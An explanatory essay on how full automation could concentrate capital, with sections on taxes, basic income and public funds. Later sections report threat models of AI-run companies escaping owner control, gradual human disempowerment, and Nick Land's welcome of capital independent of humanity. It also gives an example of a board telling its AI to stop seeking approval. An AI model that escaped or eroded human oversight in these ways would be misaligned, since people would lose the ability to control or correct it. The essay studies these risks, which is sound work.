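A bakery with two bakers gains a lot from a second oven and almost nothing from a tenth, because nobody is free to use it. As ovens are added, the rent an owner can charge for one falls and a baker's time becomes more valuable. So when the rich accumulate capital, they lower their own returns and raise other people's wages.

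How far this goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. A standard production function shows the effect on the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets and not to workers. Let K be capital and L labour, both starting at 1, with a capital share of one third:

output = (⅓K^q + ⅔L^q)^(1/q), where q = (σ − 1)/σ

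If capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output, then

capital share ÷ labour share = ½ × (K/L)^q

Suppose capital grows eightfold while the number of workers stays the same. With σ = 0.5, q is −1, so the ratio of capital income to labour income falls from ½ to 1/16 and the capital share drops to about 6 per cent. With σ = 2, q is ½, so the ratio rises to 1.41 and the capital share reaches about 59 per cent.

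| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wages | Total income from capital | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | Double | Down by three quarters | 6% |
| 1 | Double | Double | Double | 33% |
| 2 | 2.6 times as high | 1.6 times as high | 4.6 times as high | 59% |
| Infinite (a machine can replace any worker) | 3.3 times as high | Unchanged | 8 times as high | 80% |

Piketty's prediction requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, but most evidence puts it below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that inventors mostly try to save labour, which would make little sense if labour were not the scarce input. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent for most of recorded history,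 although by one measure it has recently reached 44 per cent in American business.

Full automation, in which machines can do all economically valuable work, would move the economy towards the bottom row. Robots could run the ovens and build more robots, so extra capital could be used without extra workers. Wages need not fall. With an elasticity of 2, they rise by 60 per cent, but owners' income grows much faster.

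### Who owns the capital

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, according to Trammell and Patel. If all income came from capital and all capital earned the same rate of return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

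They expect worse, because most Americans don't own the assets that would gain most. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually a share of an ordinary house, which isn't used to make chips or robots. Company shares would gain much more, but the richest 1 per cent of households hold 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 per cent hold 39 per cent, and the bottom half hold 1 per cent.

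The public often can't invest in the fastest-growing companies. Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Trammell has since become less worried about this. In a 2026 interview, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he told Patel that well under a fifth of the value of sizeable American companies was private and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long. Anthropic did so in November, but private investors had already benefited from its first five years of growth.

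If the rich also save more and earn better returns, the gap keeps widening. If one family's fortune grows by 8 per cent a year and everyone else's by 5 per cent, the family's wealth relative to everyone else's doubles about every 25 years. Until now, rising wages and heirs who squandered their inheritances have limited this. Without wages, a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back.

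Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have grown faster than rich countries on average, because they had plenty of workers and few machines. A company that opens a garment factory in Bangladesh makes its workers far more productive, but it has little reason to go there if robots sew the clothes. Oil and minerals would help only some countries, since natural resources earn about 5 per cent of world income. Foreigners also own many of the natural resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

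Trammell proposes that poor countries start buying shares in the world's companies now, through a national fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases. In the same interview, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, was less sure that poor countries would fall behind. He suggested that if freely available models stayed only months behind the best ones, Nigeria could adopt AI much as it adopted mobile banking, which is now more common there than in Germany.

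### Whether labour's share would reach zero

Some services are valuable because a person provides them. Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they bid much more for a human artist's print than for an AI's. When they learned there were 500 copies, they bid far less for the human's print, but no less for the AI's. He thinks people were paying for a connection with the artist, and that a doctor who delivers a diagnosis in person may offer something similar even if a machine makes the diagnosis.

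Trammell takes this objection seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He starts with a formula in which K is the amount of machine-made goods a person has and L the amount of human service:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction as human service, but people value each extra unit less as they get more of them. When people have one unit of each, about 9 per cent of spending goes to human service. If machine-made goods become ten times as plentiful while the amount of human service stays the same, the price of the goods falls so far that human service takes about 99 per cent of spending.

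Trammell doubts that people will get enough machine-made goods and spend the rest of their income on human services, because inventors keep adding new goods before people tire of the old ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have wrongly predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend everything else on singers. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today because rivals invented other drinks, even though nobody else can make the original. Human services also take time, so going to a concert means giving up an evening of whatever entertainment machines have invented by then.

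The soda example is good evidence about goods that resemble one another, but people may not treat a machine as just another kind of friend or nurse. Nobody has the data to show whether they do. Imas wants surveys of what people would pay to keep a human involved in each kind of work.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) makes a different objection, which is that capital's share of income can rise without ever reaching 100 per cent. For it to reach 100 per cent, either machines must be perfect substitutes for workers, or capital must keep growing forever because its return never falls below what savers demand.

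In the example with an elasticity of 2, suppose capital initially earns 12 per cent a year. The return falls as capital accumulates, but never below a third of its initial level, or 4 per cent. If savers will save for a return of 3 per cent, they keep adding capital and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. If they require 6 per cent, they stop adding capital when it has grown sixteenfold, and capital's share settles at 67 per cent.

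Albrecht thinks fast progress makes the second outcome more likely. A chip loses value mainly because next year's chip is better. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return after that loss, the machines must earn 33 per cent a year forever. A robot that could build a copy of itself in a few months would easily earn that, but Albrecht is right that Trammell and Patel assume such returns last.

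Whether capital's share of national income is 70 or 100 per cent matters less for inequality than who owns the capital. If the richest 1 per cent owned 54 per cent of all capital, as they do of public shares, a capital share of 70 per cent would give them 38 per cent of national income from capital alone.

### Who would pay a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global tax on capital, with much higher rates for the rich, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be global because capital would move even more easily than it does now. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax, and investors put all their earnings into the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes about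 seven months. The United States could force Switzerland to give up banking secrecy because the Swiss economy is small, but a tax haven where robots do the work might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Albrecht replies that even a tax nobody can escape by moving abroad would hurt workers, because people can escape it by saving less. In the same example, savers who want a 6 per cent return after a 25 per cent tax need 8 per cent before it, so they stop adding capital when it has grown fourfold instead of sixteenfold. Wages end up a third lower than without the tax, and giving workers all the revenue makes up only half of their loss.

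This is a serious problem while people still live on wages. It disappears if labour's share reaches zero, because there are then no wages to lower, but the tax still slows growth. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (2024) reaches a compatible result in a model where workers outvote owners. The workers prefer lower taxes on capital while automation is under way and higher ones in the long run.

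Trammell and Patel accept slower growth but would limit the slowdown by taxing large inheritances most heavily. Around half of what people leave is money they had expected to live long enough to spend, so taxing it discourages little saving. The United States is moving the other way. Household wealth there rose from about 270 per cent of GDP in 1997 to 465 per cent in 2021, and nearly all the increase went to households aged 55 or over, according to EconoFact's *Taxing the Great Wealth Transfer* (2026). Much of this wealth will never be taxed, partly because heirs who sell inherited shares owe nothing on gains made before they inherited them.

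In notes added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel also agreed with their critics that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue divided equally among everyone, would not discourage saving. But ownership would still concentrate in a few hands. So the choice between the two taxes depends on whether the aim is to give everyone a decent living or to stop a few people from owning nearly everything.

### Whether human owners would keep their property

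Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks the essay focuses on the wrong problem. It assumes that humans still own the capital, can control machines much cleverer than themselves, and can rely on courts to enforce their claims to entire galaxies. If AI systems are allowed to own property, they will be the best investors and end up with most of it. If they aren't, he doubts that the law could keep up with an economy they run, and groups with wealth but no power have often lost their wealth.

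Trammell and Patel say they only want to explore what follows if Piketty's model applies to an automated economy. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection. A related worry is that voters would lose their influence once nobody needed their labour. In response to this, they suggest that ordinary people could keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, for example with bioweapons. A world that relied on this for its stability would be in far greater danger of extinction than one that was merely unequal.

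Mowshowitz also asks why inequality should matter if everyone is rich. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing while other people owned galaxies. If output grew tenfold, a tax of 5 per cent of it would raise the equivalent of half of today's national income. But he agrees that wealth turns into power, and that this is a reason to fear inequality.

### What has happened to jobs so far

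Full automation is a long way from today's labour market. The most worrying evidence concerns young people. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They did not find the same across the whole workforce.

Other studies find smaller effects. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number employed. According to a November report by Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Imas says any effect is hard to see in work by the Budget Lab at Yale,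 though he allows that junior software developers may be finding fewer jobs than the earlier trend implied. He works for an AI company, but the Canadian result supports his caution, because a fall in hiring that extends to jobs where AI is hardly used can't be mainly due to AI.

A slow loss of good jobs might be harder to deal with than a sudden one. Telephone companies gradually automated their switchboards between 1920 and 1940, and many operators found other work at lower pay. Imas points out that governments spent quickly during the pandemic because unemployment jumped. They might do little about workers who drift into worse jobs.

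Some economists think firms will automate more than is in their collective interest. A firm that replaces its staff keeps all the savings, while the loss of those workers' spending falls mostly on other firms. Gerry Tsoukalas and Brett Falk therefore propose taxing automation that eliminates jobs, in a paper discussed by London Futurists. Imas doubts that lost spending could shrink the economy, because the owners of the machines would have to stop both consuming and investing, even though new data centres and factories would be more profitable than ever.

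### What inequality has to do with survival

Extreme inequality would threaten human survival only if it made people worse at avoiding disasters, and the evidence that it does is mixed.

One argument is that unequal societies cooperate badly against shared dangers. In *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game* (2011), Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues tested this with a game. Six players each started with €40 and could pay up to €4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they had an even chance of losing everything. In some groups, the researchers created inequality by fixing the first three rounds so that half the players paid €12 in total and the others paid nothing.

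Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of the ten unequal groups did. When players could announce what they planned to pay, seven equal groups and six unequal groups succeeded. Unequal groups did best when the richer players quickly paid more. With ten groups of each kind, chance could explain much of the difference, but the experiment suggests that inequality makes cooperation harder and that communication can largely offset this effect.

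The best evidence from real governments is *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* (2025), by Eli Rau and Susan Stokes. They compared countries where elected leaders had weakened courts, elections or the press with countries where leaders had not, and found that income inequality was one of the strongest predictors of this weakening. Old and rich democracies were also vulnerable, though wealth may have offered some protection. This is a correlation, and weak democratic institutions may also cause inequality.

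The evidence linking inequality to civil war is stronger for gaps between ethnic groups than for gaps between individuals. Several well-known studies found no clear link between a country's overall income inequality and civil war. But Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch's *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011) found that, after the Cold War, ethnic groups much poorer or much richer than their country's average were more likely to fight the government than groups near it. AI could widen such gaps if one region or group owned the machines.

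Civil wars kill many people without threatening humanity as a whole. A war between major powers is more dangerous, and the inequality that matters for that risk is between states. If one country were about to outgrow all the others, as Trammell and Patel think possible, its rivals would have a reason to attack before that happened, whether its factories were owned privately or by the state.

A third worry is that the rich will protect themselves and stop caring about everyone else. *Self-Protection Investment Exacerbates Air Pollution Exposure Inequality in Urban China* (Cong Sun, Matthew Kahn and Siqi Zheng, 2017) used records of online purchases to show that richer people were more likely to buy air filters, which work much better than cheap masks. Yet China's government cut fine-particle pollution by about 40 per cent between 2013 and 2021, so private filters did not prevent public action.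 The rich could not shield themselves from a misaligned AI that killed everyone, so shielding is a bigger problem for the smaller disasters that might otherwise serve as warnings.

Great wealth can help supply a public good, because one rich donor can pay without waiting for others to contribute. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have paid for much of the charitable work on AI safety, which makes the field dependent on their judgment.

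Inequality also changes who gains from taking risks. In Charles Jones's model, the average American needs 6 per cent growth to justify a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. A worker whose income didn't grow would bear the risk and gain nothing. A person who consumes ten times the average should demand 69 per cent growth if γ is 2, since more money would add little to an already comfortable life. If owners cared only about consumption, concentrating the gains from AI should make almost everyone more cautious.

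The people who build AI don't behave this way. They may think the risk is smaller, expect rivals to build AI anyway, or want influence and status, which never lose their appeal because they depend on having more than others. Inequality is most dangerous when combined with this last motive, because a few people then have both a reason to risk everyone's lives and the means to do so.

### Cash, public funds and shared ownership

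The best-known remedy is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) calculated how productive AI must be for its profits to pay for one without new taxes, even if AI created no new jobs. For payments worth 11 per cent of GDP, AI would have to be about five or six times as productive as existing automation. If the state took 33 per cent of the profits instead of the present 15, about three times would be enough. Stronger competition between AI companies would lower prices for customers, but it would also lower profits, so AI would have to be more productive to fund the payments.

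Governments may find it harder to raise money just when they need more. The American government gets most of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, which fall largely on wages. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates AI's effect on federal debt under scenarios that include a rise in capital's share of income.

People who lived on a basic income would also depend on whoever was in power. Imas thinks this could be dangerous if they had no work to fall back on. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* makes a similar point and argues instead for what the philosopher John Rawls called a property-owning democracy, in which many people own productive assets from the start.

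Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main proposals by how much control they give citizens.

| Proposal | What citizens receive | What could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cash from taxes | A new government, or companies moving abroad |
| Public wealth fund | Dividends or services from shares the state owns | A new government |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, with votes | Selling them, choosing badly, or a government that confiscates them |

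They also mention giving each citizen a switch that can turn off some of the machines, so that people who no longer have jobs could in effect strike. They admit the switches could be dangerous. They think critics may be too pessimistic about simple transfers, since every rich country already supports many elderly and disabled people who do not work. But those people have working relatives who vote, and most workers expect to grow old themselves.

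Public wealth funds have the best record. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Norway's fund was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, and owns small stakes in thousands of foreign companies. Both began with oil, which the state could tax because nobody could move the deposits. A country without such a resource would have to raise the money from taxpayers, and that money would buy far more shares before an AI boom than after.

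All of these remedies are compatible with capitalism while they stay fairly small. But if nearly all income came from capital, a public fund would have to own half of the country's capital to provide half of its income, and private owners would no longer hold a clear majority. Giving shares to individuals would keep capital private, but some people would sell their shares and others would buy them, so the state would have to restrict sales or give new shares to each generation to keep ownership widely spread.

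## Whether people keep any power in an economy that does not need them

Public funds, taxes on capital and shared ownership all depend on governments that want ordinary people to have a share. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies have looked after people largely because they needed them, and that AI could remove that need. The title refers to the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over the work that made institutions depend on people. This can happen without AI rebelling or suddenly improving.

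### Why institutions have served people

People influence the economy, the state and culture deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying, because these systems can't run without people. A café sells decent coffee because its customers have money, and they have money mainly because other businesses need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century.

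Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that lives on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and a ruler who orders troops to attack a crowd needs them to obey. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the elite Alpha unit refused to carry out an attack on the Russian parliament that obedient machines would have carried out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

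Ideas have also depended on people to spread. An ideology that ruins the community of its believers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, a harmful ideology could keep spreading whatever happened to the people who believed it.

### How one loss leads to another

Competition pushes companies to hand decisions over to AI, as Growiec and Prettner also argue. AI is cheap to copy, can run all night and is not subject to a minimum wage. Few students will train for ten years for a job they expect AI to take over, so skilled people become scarcer even before AI can do the work, which makes automation more attractive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete first with teams of people and AI, and only later with AI alone. If so, the people in those teams would keep their influence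 longer than everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another, for example by having the government tax AI companies and support people who have lost their jobs, only moves the problem from one system to the other. The companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to keep the tax low. If the tax goes ahead anyway, people depend on payments from a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Similarly, if the government regulates what people read to protect them from manipulative AI, it gains more control over what they believe.

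The argument assumes that AI keeps improving, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out in a critique of such scenarios. Progress since January 2025 has made that assumption more reasonable, at least for work done on a computer. It's less certain that losses in one area will spread to the others. Companies have often bought political influence, but governments have also broken up companies, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate which tendency is stronger.

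### Where lost influence becomes a danger to life

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any real say over where civilisation is going. That would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost its prospects, but not extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues write in the last of their six main claims that if people lose enough influence, "even basic self-preservation and sustenance may become unfeasible." They distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get necessities. AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, or companies might neglect the supply chains that feed people because other customers pay more. They don't estimate how likely relative disempowerment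 is to become absolute.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (2017), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz had already worked out how the first of these might happen. They imagine AI systems that nobody owns, which earn money and spend it on energy and materials to make more AI. At first people gain from cheaper goods. As the machines multiply, they bid up the price of things in fixed supply, especially land. Machines also get better at turning resources into new machines, while a child needs as much food as ever. The population could shrink without anyone starving if many couples decided they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

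A simple calculation shows how relative loss can become absolute. Suppose people and machines together spend a fixed fraction of all income on renting land. If people spent everything they had on land, then

largest share of land people could rent = their share of world income ÷ fraction of all income spent on land

How much land people can rent depends on their share of world income, however rich they are in absolute terms. If land takes 10 per cent of all income and people receive 1 per cent of all income, they can rent at most a tenth of the land, even if they can afford a thousand times as many gadgets as today. But farmers now grow crops on only about 12 per cent of the world's land, which people could rent with 1.2 per cent of world income. A few per cent would therefore be enough to live on. To die out this way, people would have to lose almost all their income, and whoever controlled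 the rest would have to refuse to give them enough to live on.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest protecting people by giving them land and permanent rights to energy that the law forbids them to sell. Without the ban, many would sell, because the machines could offer more than any human buyer. Governments could also tax land, which wouldn't discourage production, since nobody produces land. But both measures depend on the machines respecting property rights. The economists say that if the machines became far more intelligent than people, people might be no more able to enforce their rights than a two-year-old is against adults.

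The argument depends on the assumption that nobody owns the AI. If people own it, they receive its income, and the machines can't outbid humanity as a whole, although rich owners can still outbid poor people. Lost influence therefore leads to extinction only if people don't control the AI and it doesn't care whether they live, or if its human owners let everyone else die.

### Companies that trade with one another

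In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the computer scientists Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) describe how AI might escape its owners' control without anyone intending it. In their scenario, idealists set up companies run entirely by AI, perhaps to make finance more transparent or supply chains more efficient. Similar companies later take over mining, oil drilling and forestry. Eventually a group of them can make everything it needs, from ore to finished robots. People can then no longer influence these companies by refusing to work for them or buy from them.

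Critch and Krueger say that an economy in which machines do most of the trading is bleak but doesn't threaten human survival until people can no longer stop it or reverse its effects on the planet. They call their reasoning the Human Fragility Argument. People need clean water, breathable air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, but engineers can already build machines that work under the sea or on Mars. Most ways of changing the Earth would make it uninhabitable for people, so an unstoppable economy that nobody had made safe would probably kill them as a side effect.

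A real machine economy would develop from companies that people had founded on a habitable planet, under laws against pollution. It would therefore differ from the argument's analogy, a planet chosen at random, which would almost certainly be unliveable. Much of the damage would probably appear gradually, so the danger depends mostly on whether people could still intervene when they noticed it. Critch and Krueger don't claim to know how much safety work would be enough.

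Critch has since become more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually gives up control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. The estimate is a personal judgment and doesn't come from a model. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells stories in which humanity dies out even though no single person or machine is responsible.

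These stories need to explain what happened to the shareholders. An automated company that obeyed its owners would pay them dividends, and it would change course if they were running out of food. The scenario is deadly only if the companies have no owners, stop obeying their owners, or have owners who, as in the AI race, are afraid to slow down because rivals would overtake them.

Owners might also fail to notice that their machines were serving other machines. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) study firms whose AI helps to produce and promote more AI. Machines programmed to favour machines could then displace machines that produce efficiently. They ask how far competition can prevent this, and stress that AI must be transparent. A firm has good reason to replace software that orders useless robots, but it may go on paying for them if it can't see what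 the software is doing.

### What happens in states that live on oil

Some governments already depend very little on their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a fully automated economy to an oil state. A government funded by oil needs a few workers to extract it and soldiers to guard it, but earns little by educating everyone else. Drago and Laine expect governments funded by taxes on AI companies to have the same incentives. The effect could be stronger with AI, because oil runs out and takes some people to produce, whereas AI might replace the workers, the officials and the army.

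Research on oil states supports part of this comparison. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by Smith and Waldner, describes a large body of work linking oil to autocracy, weak institutions, civil conflict and slower growth. Political scientists disagree about whether oil is the cause. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, tracks countries over long periods and finds that growing resource revenues did not generally make them less democratic. Smith and Waldner trace much of the apparent pattern to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa.

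Norway is the best-known exception. It had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and it has saved much of the revenue for its citizens. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies did not. In a model described by Princeton University, regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to escape the resource curse. But a fall in commodity prices can push even a diverse economy into dependence on resources, and it may then struggle to get out.

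One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that two of its examples, Norway and Congo, differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better comparison. From 1995 to 2014, both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

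Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, in *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), attribute such differences largely to fear of revolt. Oman's ruler faced a serious rebellion and had reason to buy public support. If they are right, rulers with automated police would have less reason to provide for their people, because they would have less to fear from an uprising. But even in Equatorial Guinea, child deaths fell by more than half. Oil states are reasonable evidence that rulers who don't need their people can neglect them, but not that such rulers let whole populations die out.

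### Shares, jobs, votes and loyal AI

Critics of the disempowerment argument think people would have other protections once nobody needed their labour. Many pensioners already live on investments, and under full automation everyone might do the same. This would work for people who owned enough, as long as courts still enforced their claims. But an owner who lost everything could not earn it back, and the poorer half of Americans own hardly any shares.

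In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power if automated companies kept paying them. The reader thought it more likely that a few people would gain dangerous power than that all of humanity would lose power. This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would be disempowered. Even if the reader is right, people without shares could still lose their power, although humanity would probably survive.

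Other critics rely on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain from trading even with someone who does everything better. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or dig 50 gardens in a day, while a person can write one report or dig one garden. The machine gives up two reports for each garden it digs, while the person gives up only one, so the person should dig and the machine should write. But if owners can run another machine for $10 a day, it can dig a garden for 20 cents, and nobody will pay the person more than that for a day's work. If computing power were so scarce that a machine cost $10,000 a day, the person could earn up to $200. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only while machines remain expensive.

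Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how machines could make wages collapse. Let A be the level of technology, L the number of workers including AI, K capital such as factories and railways, and W land. With illustrative exponents,

output = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

The wage is again what one more worker adds to output, and land stays fixed in each of these cases.

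| What changes | Effect on wages |
|---|---|
| AI makes the workforce 1,000 times larger | Fall by 94% |
| The workforce and capital both grow 1,000-fold | Fall by half |
| The same, and technology becomes twice as productive | Roughly unchanged |

Wages are most likely to collapse suddenly if companies can copy AI much faster than they can build factories and railways. Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Technology might keep wages up for a long time, but he thinks progress must eventually slow while land remains scarce. He doesn't predict mass starvation, because people could also live on dividends, welfare or charity.

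Those payments may depend on voters. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company for AI agents, acknowledges that such companies might come to control much of the economy, but argues that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how this protection could fail if robots gain legal personhood, become the main producers and consumers, and outnumber humans in the electorate. Legislators could prevent that outcome by refusing to let machines vote. But one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* expects resistance to giving AI legal rights to be among the first safeguards to weaken.

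In a working democracy, a politician could probably win an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the machines prospered. But under full automation, a government that lost could ignore the result if its automated police and army obeyed it and not the courts. Voters are therefore best placed to set rules for these forces while governments still need human officers, who can refuse an illegal order.

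The last protection is AI that faithfully serves its users. People could ask it whether they were losing control and what to do about it, and it would have no reason to let them starve. Another participant in the same discussion doubted this would be enough, because an AI that does what people want may also respect their wish not to think about an unpleasant problem. The protection also depends on whom the AI serves, since a tax office's AI would work for the tax office. Loyal AI would make extinction much less likely, but people could still lose influence by handing over decisions one at a time. A company's board, for example, might tell its AI to stop asking for approval because competitors decided faster.

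### Nick Land's capital without people

Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, thinks capital will probably become independent of humanity and doesn't want anyone to stop it. In *Machinic Desire* (1993), he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that builds itself out of its enemy's resources. A year later, in *Meltdown*, he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

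Land's science fiction rests on a claimed feedback loop in which profits pay for better machines, which produce more profits. In his account, people are useful to this process while it depends on workers and customers, but after that their needs only slow it down. Land also doubts that a very intelligent machine would keep serving goals people gave it. He expects machines that use their resources to become more intelligent to overtake those that use them for anything else. Andreessen's manifesto names Land among its "patron saints", although Andreessen expects people to benefit from the technology.

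Like Kulveit and colleagues, Land expects competition to favour whatever grows fastest. But they describe incentives that laws might change, whereas Land treats laws mainly as delays. It's hard to say what evidence would prove him wrong, because he could dismiss any successful restraint as temporary. One such restraint, the phase-out of CFCs, has lasted for decades even though it ended a profitable business. Capital also still depends on people to enforce contracts and property rights, and Land doesn't show that this will change.

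### Whether capitalism is the cause

An economy in which machines owned themselves and nobody earned a wage would no longer be capitalism as usually defined, but capitalism could lead to it. Most people depend on wages, companies profit by replacing workers, and the companies can use those profits to influence the law. A national government can relieve some of the pressure to replace workers by requiring every company to keep people in charge of important decisions. Each company would bear the cost, but none would lose customers to a domestic rival that ignored the rule.

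Governments can't protect themselves from foreign competitors in the same way. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), removing AI from a country's armed forces would endanger its security once other armed forces relied on AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and others, who conclude from research on competition between states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". A socialist government with a powerful rival would also have reason to automate its army and economy.

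Rulers may want to replace people even without a foreign threat, because obedient AI officials won't take bribes or organise a coup. A state that owned all the machines would need its citizens as little as a private company would, and those citizens would have no other owner to turn to. Public ownership would protect people only if they could still remove the officials in charge.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems can own. They expect such measures to buy time, but admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. If only some countries adopted these measures, the others might end up with the most powerful economies while their people had the least power.

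## Central planning, its record, and whether AI could revive it

A state that owned all the machines might neglect its people, but it could be more careful with dangerous technology than competing companies are. Lovely and Couldry blame capitalism for the danger from AI but don't compare capitalism with another system. The Soviet Union can serve as a comparison because for about sixty years the state owned nearly all industry and planners in Moscow decided what most factories made.

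### The Soviet record

In 1960 the Aral Sea in Soviet Central Asia was the world's fourth-largest lake, covering about 68,000 square kilometres. Planners diverted the two rivers that fed it to irrigate cotton, knowing that it would shrink. By 1990 it had lost about half its area and two thirds of its water. Fishermen who had once landed more than 40,000 tonnes a year had nothing left to catch, and the wind blew salt and pesticides from the dry seabed over nearby towns. Los Angeles had done the same on a much smaller scale when it drained Owens Lake in the 1920s. But regulators later made the city spend more than $2 billion controlling the dust, whereas nobody could make the Soviet planners pay. The countries that became independent in 1991 kept irrigating cotton, and most of the remaining lake dried up too.

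The Chernobyl nuclear reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Because of a design flaw, the reaction could surge for a moment when operators inserted the control rods to stop it. Engineers had noticed this at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't know how dangerous it was. About 30 people died within months. A group of UN agencies and affected governments estimated in 2005 that the radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. The Soviet government made no public statement for two days, until after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Private owners can be careless too. The company running the Fukushima plant calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach about 15 metres there, but it had not built a higher wall by the time a tsunami struck in 2011.

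The Soviet biological weapons programme is a clear case of a state taking a grave risk without a profit motive. The United States ended its own programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then secretly enlarged its programme and hid much of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who left for the United States in 1992, estimated that about 60,000 people worked on the programme at its height. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat until 1992. But the Soviet Union also proposed the worldwide eradication of smallpox in 1958, and it gave about 1.4 billion doses of vaccine to the effort.

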